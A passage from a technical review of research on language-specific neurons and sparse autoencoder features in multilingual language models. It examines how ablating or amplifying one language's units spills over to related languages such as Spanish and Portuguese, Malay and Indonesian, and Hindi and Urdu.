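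### Overlap without a common script or ancestor

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* applies LAPE to 18 languages in two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3, which specializes in Southeast Asian languages. It uses about 30,000 words per language, far fewer than other studies, but the sentences are translations of one another, so differences in topic cannot affect which neurons are selected.

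In SeaLLMs-v3 7B, the sets of neurons for Indonesian and Malay overlap strongly. The two languages are largely mutually intelligible and both use the Latin alphabet. Chinese overlaps with Japanese, and French, Italian and Portuguese overlap with one another, much as in LLaMA-2. Haitian Creole, which takes most of its vocabulary from French but spells it differently, overlaps with French. These results are Jaccard similarities between sets of neurons and don't measure the damage from ablating them.

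Vietnamese shares a moderate number of neurons with Thai, although the two belong to different families and Thai has its own script. The paper suggests regional or historical ties as the reason. Heavy training on Southeast Asian text might also be enough to make a model process the two languages similarly.

The second unexpected overlap is among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which are spoken in South America, the Caribbean and East Africa. Linguists can't establish a common ancestor for them, but all three use Latin letters and are rare in training data. The paper suggests that the neurons they share may be more general.

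The paper also scores translations with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation and runs from 0 to 100. When the prompt named the target language, SeaLLMs-v3 7B scored 30.5 for French and 30.0 for Indonesian, but 5.1 for Haitian Creole, 3.1 for Swahili and 0.6 for Quechua. Neurons that fire on all three low-scoring languages may be responding to unfamiliar text in a familiar alphabet. If so, ablating "Quechua" neurons could damage Swahili even if the model stores nothing about the two languages together. A comparison between related and unrelated languages would therefore have to match them on the model's proficiency in them as well as on script.

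*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* measures overlap differently. It starts from the idea that a model moves text from a language-specific region of its internal space into a shared region, processes the meaning there, and moves the result back out. For each language, the experimenters took the average position of 1,000 sentences as the centre of its region. They scored each neuron by how far adding its vector moved the model's representation towards a chosen centre. The 1,000 best neurons for moving towards the shared region come from layers 1 to 20 of LLaMA3-8B, and the 1,000 best for moving back out to a language come from layers 21 to 32.

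| Jaccard similarity, LLaMA3-8B | Dutch–Italian | Japanese–Korean | Japanese–Italian | Japanese–Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons moving towards the shared region | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Neurons moving back to a language | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The scoring does not require a neuron to be inactive on other languages, so all the similarities are high. A value of 0.23 means that Japanese and Dutch share about 370 of their 1,000 outgoing neurons, whereas two random draws from those layers would share about six. The differences between pairs are therefore more informative than the values themselves. The paper takes them as evidence that transfer neurons are specific to language families, but it groups Dutch, Italian and English as one family and Japanese and Korean as another. Dutch and Italian belong to different branches of Indo-European and share an alphabet. Linguists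 have not established that Japanese and Korean are related, and their scripts differ.

Japanese and Korean have similar grammar, with the verb at the end of the sentence, and both have borrowed many words from Chinese. The paper found that both lie far from English in the model's internal space, while Dutch and Italian lie close to it. Languages in the same direction take similar movements to reach, so the model may use the same neurons for them. This explanation doesn't require a shared script or ancestor. The paper also measured how closely each neuron's activity tracked whether a sentence came from the English, Dutch and Italian group or the Japanese and Korean group. The link was clearest among the neurons involved in moving back to a language. Neither this result nor the overlap figures measure how much ablating one language's neurons harms the model's performance in another.

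### Indonesian and Malay under intervention

For Indonesian and Malay, there is some evidence beyond neuron overlap. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tests whether changing a language's neurons moves the model towards that language. The model receives an incomplete factual sentence, such as one about the country whose capital is Dublin. The paper compares the probability of the answer in the sentence's own language with the probability of the same answer in a target language, before and after changing the target's neurons. The score is the percentage of sentences in which the balance shifts towards the target. The test excludes questions where any two languages have the same answer, such as "Jerman", which means Germany in both Indonesian and Malay.

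They amplified neurons by fixing each one at a high value taken from text in the target language, and suppressed neurons by fixing each one at the 10th percentile of its activations in the sentence. A score near 100% after amplification, or near 0% after suppression, means the neurons support the target language more than the sentence's language. If the neurons support both languages equally, the score should be near 50% in either case.

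| Malay neurons changed | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified, English sentence | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Amplified, Indonesian sentence | 48% | 57% | 86% |
| Suppressed, English sentence | 10% | 15% | 4% |
| Suppressed, Indonesian sentence | 39% | 47% | 44% |

The Malay neurons clearly matter, since changing them almost always shifts the balance between Malay and English in the expected direction, but they do much less to separate Malay from Indonesian. When the experimenters suppressed them, the Malay answer came out ahead of the Indonesian one in nearly half of the sentences. The percentages are consistent with a test of 185 sentences, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points at 50%, so two of the three suppression scores differ from an even split by no more than chance could explain. The high amplification score in SeaLLMs-v3 is an exception,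 but it falls to 53% when the neurons are set to their median value on Malay text instead of the higher one.

This comes closer to measuring spillover than an overlap count does, because it records how an intervention affects both languages. However, it counts only the direction of each shift, so it doesn't measure total damage. Malay and Indonesian answers also often differ by only a few letters, so they may begin with the same tokens, whose probabilities would rise and fall together no matter which neurons the experimenters changed.

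### Which language replaces English

Gurgurov and colleagues also switched off the neurons for a growing set of languages and recorded which language the model answered in. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 70 English questions from the Vicuna dataset. With the English neurons off, the model answered in Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. With French off as well, the replacement language was mainly Russian, with some answers in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. After they added Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, more answers came in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. After they added German, Russian and Arabic, the answers shifted to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted throughout. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of languages.

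The second step may show spillover. With French off as well as English, Russian took over, even though Spanish was also among the replacements when only English was off. If the French neurons also support Spanish and Italian, switching them off would weaken those languages and leave Russian relatively stronger. But the first step does not follow kinship, because the model replaced English with Spanish, French and Russian rather than with Dutch or German, which are Germanic languages like English. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the order as a hierarchy of languages the model falls back on, and a preference for languages with plenty of training data would explain much of it.

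The design cannot separate these explanations because each language's neurons stay off when the next language's are turned off. The effect of removing Italian alone, for example, is never measured. The test also records only the language of an answer, not its quality. A model may stop answering in Spanish but still be able to write it well, and an answer in Spanish may contain errors that the test does not detect.

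The intervention was also stronger than ordinary ablation. Setting the neurons to zero did not produce the effect, so Gurgurov and colleagues set them to −1 in Llama-3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. SiLU, the usual activation function in these models, has a minimum output of about −0.28. If the new values replaced its output, as in the standard procedure, the neurons pushed the model's representation in the opposite direction from normal, and more strongly in that direction than they could by themselves. A neuron shared by French and Spanish would then suppress both languages, which could exaggerate spillover compared with zero ablation.

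Setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution when it is active, but the Indonesian sentences in the previous experiment also suggest that it can have the opposite effect when the neuron is inactive. Setting the French neurons to zero made the French answer more likely relative to the Indonesian one in 60% to 86% of sentences, depending on the model. This is plausibly because French neurons mostly have small negative activations on Indonesian text, so zero is a slight increase. Suppressing the neurons to the 10th percentile had the expected effect, and the French answer became relatively more likely in only 8% to 17% of sentences.

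### Amplifying a relative's neurons

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* finds little sign that amplifying one language's neurons helps related languages, as it might if they shared useful neurons. On XWinograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, amplifying a language's own neurons changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by 3.4 to 7.2 points. On a test of everyday cause and effect, amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 6.0 points on average. The difference between amplifying a language's own neurons and another language's was small only on exam questions.

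These averages combine related and unrelated languages, and the results for particular pairs are inconsistent. Amplifying Malay or Indonesian neurons improved the other language's exam answers in some models, but it did not lower the other language's perplexity in Gemma 2 9B. Amplifying French neurons could lower English perplexity.

Translation tests seem to give more support for sharing between related languages. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, amplifying Malay neurons raised BLEU for translations into Indonesian, and vice versa. French and Italian neurons helped with Portuguese, and Haitian Creole neurons helped with French. But the prompt in this test told the model to translate into "the target language" without naming it. The unmodified model scored 0.65 for Indonesian with this prompt, compared with 7.34 when the prompt named the language. A model pushed towards Malay will produce many words that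 also occur in the Indonesian reference, so its BLEU score can rise even if its Indonesian has not improved.

Gurgurov and colleagues added each neuron's average activation on a language to its current value, and report better results than the other study, which overwrote that value. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, activating Romance or Germanic neurons consistently helped other languages of the same family on tests of translation, question answering, reading and logical inference. This suggests that some of the harm in the other study came from overwriting.

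Some Romance and Germanic languages also improved when the added activity came from the neurons of Chinese or Tibetan, which are unrelated to them, and Hindi and Urdu improved with almost any language's neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons may be responsible for the Hindi and Urdu gains. There is a simpler explanation, at least for logical inference. Llama-3.1 began at 13.0% in Urdu and 28.9% in Hindi on a three-option test, where guessing would give 33%. A model that scores well below chance is probably failing to give a valid answer, and many kinds of disturbance might correct that.

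### Basque, Spanish and French

Basque is a useful comparison because it has no known living relatives, but it shares the Latin alphabet with Spanish and French and has borrowed many words from neighbouring languages. Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?*, used LAPE to select neurons for Basque, Spanish, French and English. They set each language's neurons to zero in turn and measured perplexity in all four languages. Unlike most of the studies above, they measured the damage directly.

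One study tested Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-eus-8B, a version further trained on Basque text. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the neurons for Basque, Spanish or French damaged that language most. So although Basque and Spanish share an alphabet, a region and some vocabulary, the Basque neurons mattered less to Spanish than to Basque. But this is a weak test of spillover, because the target language can be damaged most even when another language is damaged nearly as much, as happened with French and Spanish in LLaMA-2.

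In Llama-eus, ablating the Basque neurons damaged another language more than Basque, so they no longer passed even this test. The English neurons failed it in both models. The additional training had reduced the Basque set by about 17% and enlarged the other three. Sarasua and Saralegi hypothesize that when a model becomes well adapted to a language, its knowledge of that language spreads over a very large number of neurons, and the few that still look specific lose their function. They say this needs more experiments.

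Their measure could also have contributed. They compared changes in perplexity, and if these were raw differences and the extra training lowered Basque perplexity, the same proportional damage would look smaller. Even so, the pattern of damage changed between the two models while Basque's script and related languages stayed the same, so spillover must also depend on how well a model knows a language.

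## Spanish, Portuguese and French in sparse autoencoder features

The experiments so far changed individual neurons, and a neuron may respond to French and Spanish for unrelated reasons. Sparse autoencoders instead find directions, each spread over many neurons and ideally representing one thing. Ablating a French direction should leave the model's Spanish mostly intact if the two languages just happen to share neurons, but should make it worse if the model uses some of the same internal signals for both.

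### From neurons to directions

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained on the activations of a finished language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while holding most of the numbers in f at zero, either by adding a penalty or by keeping only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is a feature, and the matching number in f is its activation. The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B turn the 2,048 numbers for each token into 131,072 feature activations, of which at most 32 are above zero.

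A toy example with three neurons shows why this might help. Suppose French text activates neurons 1 and 2 equally, and Spanish text activates neurons 2 and 3 equally. The languages share neuron 2, but an SAE could learn a separate direction for each: (1, 1, 0) for French and (0, 1, 1) for Spanish. The table gives the strength of each language's signal along its own direction after each of three interventions.

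| Intervention | French signal left | Spanish signal left |
|---|---|---|
| Set neuron 2 to zero | 50% | 50% |
| Remove everything along the French direction | 0% | 75% |
| Subtract only the French feature's contribution | 0% | 100% |

The second intervention is called directional ablation. If d̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, the ablated activation is

x′ = x − d̂ (d̂ᵀx)

The product d̂ᵀx measures how far the activation extends along the feature, and the formula subtracts that much. In the example, Spanish loses a quarter of its signal because the Spanish and French directions are not perpendicular. The fraction lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.5² = 0.25. Directional ablation can therefore cause some spillover even when the French feature is inactive on Spanish text.

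### French features in Gemma 2 2B

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used existing SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Their text consisted of the same sentences in ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

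Features were ranked for each language by ν, a feature's mean activation on that language minus the average of its means on the other nine. The top feature usually scored far above the rest, though some languages also had a strong second feature.

This ranking can include features shared between languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature has a mean activation of 10 on both French and Spanish and zero elsewhere. Its score for French is 10 − 10/9, or 8.9. A feature active only on French with a mean of 8 scores 8, so the shared feature ranks higher. A feature with a mean of 10 on all five languages in the Latin alphabet, and zero elsewhere, would score 10 − 40/9, or 5.6. The ranking favours features confined to a few languages over features for the whole alphabet.

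Deng and colleagues then ablated a language's top two features, one layer at a time, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which equals the log of the perplexity ratio. The loss rose much more for the target language than for the others, and they concluded that ablation can remove one language's abilities while leaving the rest almost unaffected. But comparing one language with all the others can hide damage to a related language, as a selectivity score can.

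In a separate test, Deng and colleagues ablated French features in Gemma 2 2B. The loss on French increased most, but the loss on Spanish also rose substantially in some layers. The loss on Japanese hardly changed in any layer. They attribute the effect on Spanish to features it shares with French. In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features.

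So in those six of the model's 26 layers, the experiment removed a Spanish feature along with the French ones. French and Spanish overlap in these SAE features as they do in LLaMA-2's neurons, even though an SAE could in principle have given each language its own direction. An SAE with more features might split the shared feature in two, since larger SAEs tend to break broad features into narrower ones.

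Deng and colleagues don't establish what the shared features respond to, which could be Latin-derived vocabulary, grammar or common letter sequences. Japanese is an insufficient control because it differs from French in both family and script. Vietnamese would have been a better control because it is unrelated to French but uses the Latin alphabet.

Another experiment by Deng and colleagues shows that the top features depend on more than letters. They measured how strongly French and Korean nouns activated Spanish features. On their own, the nouns produced little activation in any layer. After the beginning of a Spanish sentence, both activated the Spanish features more, and the increase was larger for French nouns. The Spanish context also weakened French features on French nouns more than Korean features on Korean nouns. They suggest that the similarity between French and Spanish may be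 responsible, but the Korean nouns were in a different script, so the difference could be due to either script or how closely the languages are related.

### Ablating two French features together

In some layers, ablating both French features damaged French by much more than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. This is superadditive damage, which Deng and colleagues call synergy. The damage to Spanish and Japanese was roughly additive in every layer. Invented numbers show the difference:

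| Rise in loss | First French feature off | Second French feature off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Japanese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Redundancy between the two French features would produce the results in the French row. If either feature is enough to signal French to later layers, removing only one does little harm. In the layers with a shared feature, ablation removes one of the top two Spanish features but may leave the other to compensate.

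The additive result outside French is weaker evidence than it appears. If ablating the first French feature doesn't affect Spanish, ablating both will do the same damage as ablating the second alone, whether or not the model has a special mechanism for each language. For Japanese, both effects are zero, so their sum is also zero. A better test would be to ablate the shared feature together with the other top Spanish feature and check whether the damage to Spanish exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Deng and colleagues report similar synergy when they ablate the top Spanish features.

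Superadditivity also affects the measurement of spillover. In the invented example, ablating only the second French feature, which Spanish shares, does 0.2 of damage to Spanish. Suppose ablating both of Spanish's top features does 1.2 of damage. Relative spillover from French to Spanish is then 100% (0.2/0.2) if the experimenter ablates only the shared feature for both languages, but 17% (0.2/1.2) if they ablate each language's top two, even though the model and the damage from the French features are the same in both cases.

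### Other languages and other filters

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found no comparable spillover when they ablated the top two features for a language in Llama 3.1 8B. They selected features active in each of 100 sentences in the target language, then removed those also active in each of 100 random-token sequences. Fewer than five features usually remained per language. Ablating the top two raised the loss substantially only for the target language, except in English, where it had almost no effect.

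The paper's main analysis covered English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. Portuguese has no close relative in that group, so the small effect on the other languages doesn't show that Spanish would have been affected as little. German and English are related, but more distantly than Portuguese and Spanish, and the model's English is hard to damage in most of these experiments.

The filter does not compare languages, so a feature active on both Portuguese and Spanish could pass it. However, it probably removes features that respond to the Latin alphabet in general, because random sequences from the model's vocabulary contain many Latin letters. This would reduce spillover due to a shared alphabet more than spillover due to kinship between languages.

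Features that distinguish closely related languages may also have little effect on which one the model writes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that a sparse set of features captures most of the direction separating Ukrainian from Russian, and Swedish from Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. Intervening on these features did not switch the output language. Patching in activations from matched examples switched it in only 6–7% of cases, compared with 0–3% without intervention. The experiment tested control over the output language at the last token and did not measure damage to prediction.

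### A rule for single-language features

Unlike Deng and colleagues, Andrylie and colleagues excluded shared features. Their method, SAE-LAPE, adapts the LAPE score to SAEs trained on the outputs of the feed-forward layers. They replaced the usual threshold with a different rule. The threshold would have been useless because so few SAE features are active at once that the 95th percentile of their firing probabilities is only 0.0007.

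1. Keep features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language.
2. Assign each feature to every language on which its firing probability is at least half of its highest probability for any language.
3. Call a feature language-specific only if it is assigned to a single language.

Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met these conditions across the 15 languages. Another 503 were assigned to two or more languages. The Romance languages had especially similar sets of shared features, as did Russian and Bulgarian. The sets for Chinese, Japanese and Korean were moderately similar.

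The rule therefore excludes the features most likely to cause spillover between related languages. If a feature fires equally often on Spanish and Portuguese, it is in neither language's set, so suppressing the Spanish set doesn't suppress it. A low off-diagonal figure is partly a result of this rule and doesn't measure how much the two languages share in the model as a whole. Andrylie and colleagues suppressed features shared by all 15 languages, but that doesn't measure the effect of suppressing features shared only by Spanish and Portuguese.

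A feature labelled as specific to one language can still respond to another. For example, a feature that fires on 40% of Spanish tokens and 19% of Portuguese tokens counts as Spanish alone. The label also depends on which languages are sampled. One German feature in layer 14 most strongly promotes *und* and *oder*, but also *och* and *og*, the Swedish and Danish words for "and". Swedish and Danish were not among the 15 languages, so the rule could not classify the feature as shared with them.

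### The Spanish and Portuguese rows

To suppress a language, Andrylie and colleagues subtracted all of its features, across all layers, at every token:

x_new = x + α z_max d

The intervention adds αz_max d at every token, where d is the feature's direction, z_max is its highest measured activation, and α is a negative scaling factor. Unlike setting a feature to zero, this subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature is active. If z_max is 10 and α is −0.1, a feature with an activation of 6 falls to 5, while an inactive one falls to −1, a value the SAE never produces. Suppressing Spanish features can therefore disturb Portuguese even on tokens where those features are inactive.

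The figures below are for Llama 3.2 1B with SAE features suppressed at α = −0.1, the mildest setting Andrylie and colleagues tried. They published the original perplexities and the increases. The log ratios were calculated from those numbers for this report.

| Features suppressed | Language tested | Original perplexity | Increase | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 25.24 | 18.5 | 0.55 |
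| Spanish | Portuguese | 28.32 | 6.8 | 0.22 |
| Spanish | French | 18.37 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | 28.32 | 484.0 | 2.90 |
| Portuguese | Spanish | 25.24 | 5.1 | 0.18 |
| Portuguese | Turkish | 61.50 | 11.0 | 0.16 |

Suppressing the Spanish features harmed Portuguese about eight times as much as French, measured by log ratio. All three languages use the Latin alphabet, so the alphabet can't account for this difference. All three are also Romance languages, but Portuguese is much closer to Spanish than French is in vocabulary and grammar. The figures are consistent with greater spillover between more closely related languages, though they come from only one row of data.

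French seems less connected to Spanish here than in LLaMA-2, where ablating the Spanish neurons harmed written French almost as much as ablating the French ones. The single-language rule may be one reason, but the models, units, interventions and measures of damage also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the rule alone.

### How asymmetric is the damage?

Suppressing Spanish features does a similar amount of damage to Portuguese (0.22) as suppressing Portuguese features does to Spanish (0.18). Suppressing a language's own features does much more damage in Portuguese, where perplexity rises from 28 to 512, than in Spanish, where it rises from about 25 to 44.

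Measured by relative spillover, this looks like a strong asymmetry in the opposite direction. Suppressing the Spanish features damages Portuguese 7% as much as suppressing the Portuguese features does, while suppressing the Portuguese features damages Spanish 33% as much as suppressing the Spanish features does. The 7% figure is low because Portuguese collapses when its own features are suppressed, so it doesn't show that Portuguese depends little on Spanish features.

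The SAE's training data may help explain that collapse. The data was 74% English, 8% German, 7% Spanish, 7% French and 4% Italian, with no Portuguese or Turkish. Andrylie and colleagues found fewer language-specific features for each of those five languages than for the others. Suppressing the Portuguese set should therefore disturb the model more than suppressing the smaller Spanish set.

The Portuguese feature set was larger, so ablating it would be expected to cause more collateral damage, but it harmed Spanish slightly less than ablating the Spanish set harmed Portuguese. The SAE was trained on Spanish but not Portuguese, so it may represent some Portuguese text with features it learned from Spanish. The asymmetry would then come partly from the SAE rather than the language model. Repeating the ablation with an SAE trained on equal amounts of both languages could test this.

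### Turkish as a fragile language

Suppressing the Portuguese features raised perplexity by 11.0 for Turkish, which is unrelated to Portuguese, and by 5.1 for Spanish. However, Turkish started from a much higher perplexity, and its log ratio is slightly lower than Spanish's.

Turkish also seems to be easily disturbed. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features shared by all 15 languages at α = −0.4, the loss per token rose by 0.23 for Turkish but only 0.10 for Spanish. These increases roughly measure each language's sensitivity. Suppressing the Portuguese features raised the loss for Spanish 1.8 times as much as suppressing the shared features did, but the loss for Turkish only 0.7 times as much. The exact ratios mean little because they compare two kinds of intervention, but the difference suggests that the damage to Spanish is more specific.

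Some features also respond to languages unrelated to the one they are assigned to. A layer 10 feature assigned to Turkish responds strongly to verb endings found in Romance languages, and a layer 8 feature assigned to Japanese responds to parts of Bulgarian words. Suppressing the Turkish features could therefore disturb Portuguese or Spanish. This wouldn't explain any damage to Turkish from suppressing Portuguese features, unless some of those features also respond to Turkish.

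The neuron results for Gemma 2 2B show the same sensitivity in Turkish. At α = −0.1, suppressing Japanese, Korean and Chinese neurons raised Turkish perplexity by 8.2, 10.1 and 5.9, respectively. Suppressing Korean neurons raised Korean perplexity by only 3.6. Ranking languages by these increases would make Turkish appear to depend on Korean neurons more than Korean does.

The same rows extend the evidence on Chinese and Japanese to another model:

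| Neurons suppressed in Gemma 2 2B | Rise in Chinese perplexity | Rise in Japanese perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| Japanese | 7.9 | 10.3 |
| Korean | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Relative spillover is at least 56% for Chinese and 45% for Japanese, since taking logarithms can only raise these ratios. Ablating the Japanese neurons harmed Chinese much more than ablating the Korean neurons did, as we would expect if shared characters link the two languages. But ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Japanese only a little more than ablating the Korean ones did, so most of that damage may be unrelated to Chinese characters.

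### Are features more selective than neurons?

In heat maps for Llama 3.2 1B at α = −0.2, Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing features had a stronger effect on the target language and a weaker effect on other languages than suppressing neurons did. They take this as evidence that the features are more monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single thing.

The difference could also come from the selection rules. Each feature had to belong to only one language, whereas the neurons apparently came from the original LAPE rule, which has no such requirement. A fair comparison would apply the single-language requirement to both or to neither. It would also match the overall strength of the interventions, because subtracting a fraction of a neuron's maximum activation may not disturb the model as much as subtracting the same fraction of a feature's.

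The features look less selective when measured by accuracy on XWinograd, the pronoun test, where guessing would give 50%. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the Portuguese features in every layer at α = −0.2, accuracy fell from 66% to 52% in Portuguese, but also from 81% to 51% in English and from 64% to 48% in Chinese. Suppressing the French features, of which there were only 11, left accuracy unchanged even in French. An intervention that mainly raises one language's perplexity can therefore still reduce task accuracy to near chance in other languages too.

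Restricting the suppression to layers 3–13 eliminated the collapse. Suppressing the Portuguese features lowered Portuguese accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and English accuracy by 2.0, while French accuracy rose by 2.4. Suppressing the French features lowered French accuracy by 4.8 points and left Portuguese almost unchanged. The original scores have standard errors of 2.9 points for Portuguese and 5.3 for French, so the test is too small to reveal modest spillover between these two languages. It also has no Spanish questions.

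## Hindi, Marathi and Urdu: script and kinship pulled apart

Hindi, Marathi and Urdu offer a better test of whether script or kinship causes ablation damage to spread than French and Spanish, which share both an alphabet and an ancestor. Hindi and Marathi are related, and both use the Devanagari script. Urdu is much closer to Hindi than Marathi is, with nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary, but it uses a form of the Arabic script and shares no letters with Hindi. If ablating Hindi neurons damages Marathi more than Urdu, script is the likelier cause, while greater damage to Urdu would make kinship the likelier cause.

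### What script and kinship each predict

Mondal and colleagues applied LAPE to English and nine Indian languages. Devanagari is the only script shared by two of these languages. The table shows how much damage each account predicts when the Hindi neurons are turned off.

| Language tested | Relation to Hindi | Script | If script matters | If kinship matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | Same branch (Indo-Aryan) | Devanagari | High | Moderate |
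| Urdu | Same branch, nearly the same grammar | Arabic-based | Low | High |
| Punjabi, Bengali | Same branch | One each | Low | Moderate |
| Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam | Different family (Dravidian) | One each | Low | Low |

Marathi and Bengali allow a fair comparison for script, since both are related to Hindi but only Marathi shares its Devanagari script. Urdu and Tamil allow one for kinship, since neither uses Devanagari and only Urdu is related to Hindi. The set has no unrelated language written in Devanagari, such as Bodo, a Tibeto-Burman language of north-east India, so these comparisons can show whether a shared script adds to the damage between related languages, but not whether a shared script is enough to cause spillover by itself.

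Vocabulary complicates the test because formal Hindi takes many of its words from Sanskrit, while formal Urdu takes them from Persian and Arabic. Mondal and colleagues selected their neurons on Wikipedia articles, where the two languages differ more than they do in conversation. Weak spillover between them on such text would not rule out an effect of kinship. Marathi shares much of Hindi's Sanskrit vocabulary, often with the same spelling, so strong spillover between Hindi and Marathi could come from shared words as well as shared letters.

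According to *Investigating Lexical Sharing in Multilingual Machine Translation for Indian Languages* (2023), many Bengali words sound exactly like their Hindi counterparts because both languages borrowed them from Sanskrit. If this shared vocabulary causes spillover even when the scripts differ, performance in Bengali should fall too. The paper describes converting Bengali text into Devanagari as mostly straightforward, so an experimenter could test the same sentences in both scripts. Nepali would provide a second Indo-Aryan relative of Hindi that uses Devanagari, alongside Marathi.

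A script can affect a language model only through the tokens that represent it. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that two widely used tokenisers, OpenAI's cl100k_base and the one in Qwen2.5, average about one character per token on Devanagari. With such a tokeniser, Hindi and Marathi texts consist largely of the same small set of tokens, and a neuron that responds to a common vowel sign would fire often on both. With OpenAI's later o200k_base, a Marathi text takes 1.82 times as many tokens as its English equivalent, down from 5.04 with cl100k_base, and a Hindi text takes 1.57 times as many, down from 4.78. Its Devanagari tokens are longer, so they are more likely to be pieces of words that only one of the languages uses. If shared characters cause the spillover, it should therefore weaken as tokenisers improve. These figures may not apply to Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, which have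 their own tokenisers.

### The Indian matrices

Mondal and colleagues recorded activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language. For the Indian set, they drew two heat maps for each model, one showing the neuron overlap between each pair of languages and the other showing the change in perplexity, measured on 100,000 tokens. The accompanying text gives no values for Hindi–Marathi or Hindi–Urdu and does not compare the two pairs, so it does not establish whether script or kinship matters more.

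The most informative part of such a perplexity matrix is the Hindi column, which shows how much ablating each language's neurons affects Hindi. Using the four Dravidian sets as a baseline would show the excess spillover from Marathi and from Urdu. Comparing values along the Hindi row is riskier because Mondal and colleagues use raw differences in perplexity.

Even in the Hindi column, the Marathi and Urdu neuron sets may differ in size, and the model may handle one of the two languages better than the other. Meta lists Hindi, but not Marathi or Urdu, among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports.

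### The same neuron in a different set of languages

Mondal and colleagues also ran LAPE on the seven languages that Tang and colleagues had used. English is the only one that is also in the Indian set. The choice of languages matters because LAPE can't measure how a neuron responds to a language outside the set.

The table below gives the LAPE scores of three imaginary neurons. Each fires on 60% of tokens in the languages listed and 1% of tokens in all others. The first column of scores uses the ten-language Indian set, and the second uses a seven-language set whose only Indian language is Hindi.

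| Languages on which the neuron fires | Indian set | Hindi and six non-Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Hindi and Marathi | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Punjabi and Bengali | 1.69 | 0.47 |
| Highest possible score | 2.30 | 1.95 |

In the second set, the three neurons look identical, and LAPE would label all of them Hindi neurons. Ablating them would damage Marathi badly and Urdu somewhat less. In the Indian set, the third neuron has a much higher score and could easily fall outside the lowest 1%, so that LAPE would not select it for any language. Ablating the Hindi neurons would then do less damage to Urdu, even though the model is the same. A set with many related languages thus tends to exclude the neurons that the whole group shares, which would make kinship look less important. The second neuron is more likely to be selected than the third because only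 two languages share it.

The choice of languages in each experiment also affects comparisons between published matrices. The LLaMA-2 experiments included no Romance languages besides French and Spanish, whereas the Indian set includes four Indo-Aryan relatives of Hindi. That difference alone could make spillover stronger between French and Spanish than between Hindi and Urdu.

Mondal and colleagues tried a second selection rule, Activation Probability 90p, which selects neurons for each language separately and gives every language the same number. But because it never compares languages, it has no obvious way to exclude neurons that the model uses for all of them.

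### Is zero really "off"?

An idle neuron's activation is usually not zero. Mondal and colleagues found an average activation of −0.27 in Llama 3.1 on Hindi text, with a 75th percentile of −0.06 and a 90th percentile of 0.14, so zero is higher than at least three quarters of the values. The figures for English, Vietnamese, Urdu and Chinese are almost the same.

Mondal and colleagues also tried fixing neurons at low percentiles of their activations, but the 10th percentile is not a neutral "off" value either. For Hindi in Llama 3.1 it is −0.68, which is lower than the activation function can produce, so these values probably describe the function's input. The function turns −0.68 into about −0.23, close to its minimum of −0.28. If the researchers set the input to −0.68, the neuron still contributes to the layer's output, with the opposite sign from when it is active. If they set the output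 to −0.68, that value is outside the neuron's normal range.

The choice can change the pattern of spillover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron assigned to Hindi has the following average gate values:

| | Hindi text | Marathi text | Urdu text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal gate value | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Size of change when set to 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Size of change when set to −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

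Setting the neuron to zero disturbs Urdu 19% as much as Hindi, even though the neuron is normally inactive on Urdu. Setting it to −0.20 instead lowers that figure to 5%. The same change raises the figure for Marathi from 63% to 70%. Summed over hundreds of neurons, such differences could affect which of the two languages appears closer to Hindi.

Mondal and colleagues tested question answering with XQuAD, where the model had to find the answer to a question in a passage. The F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

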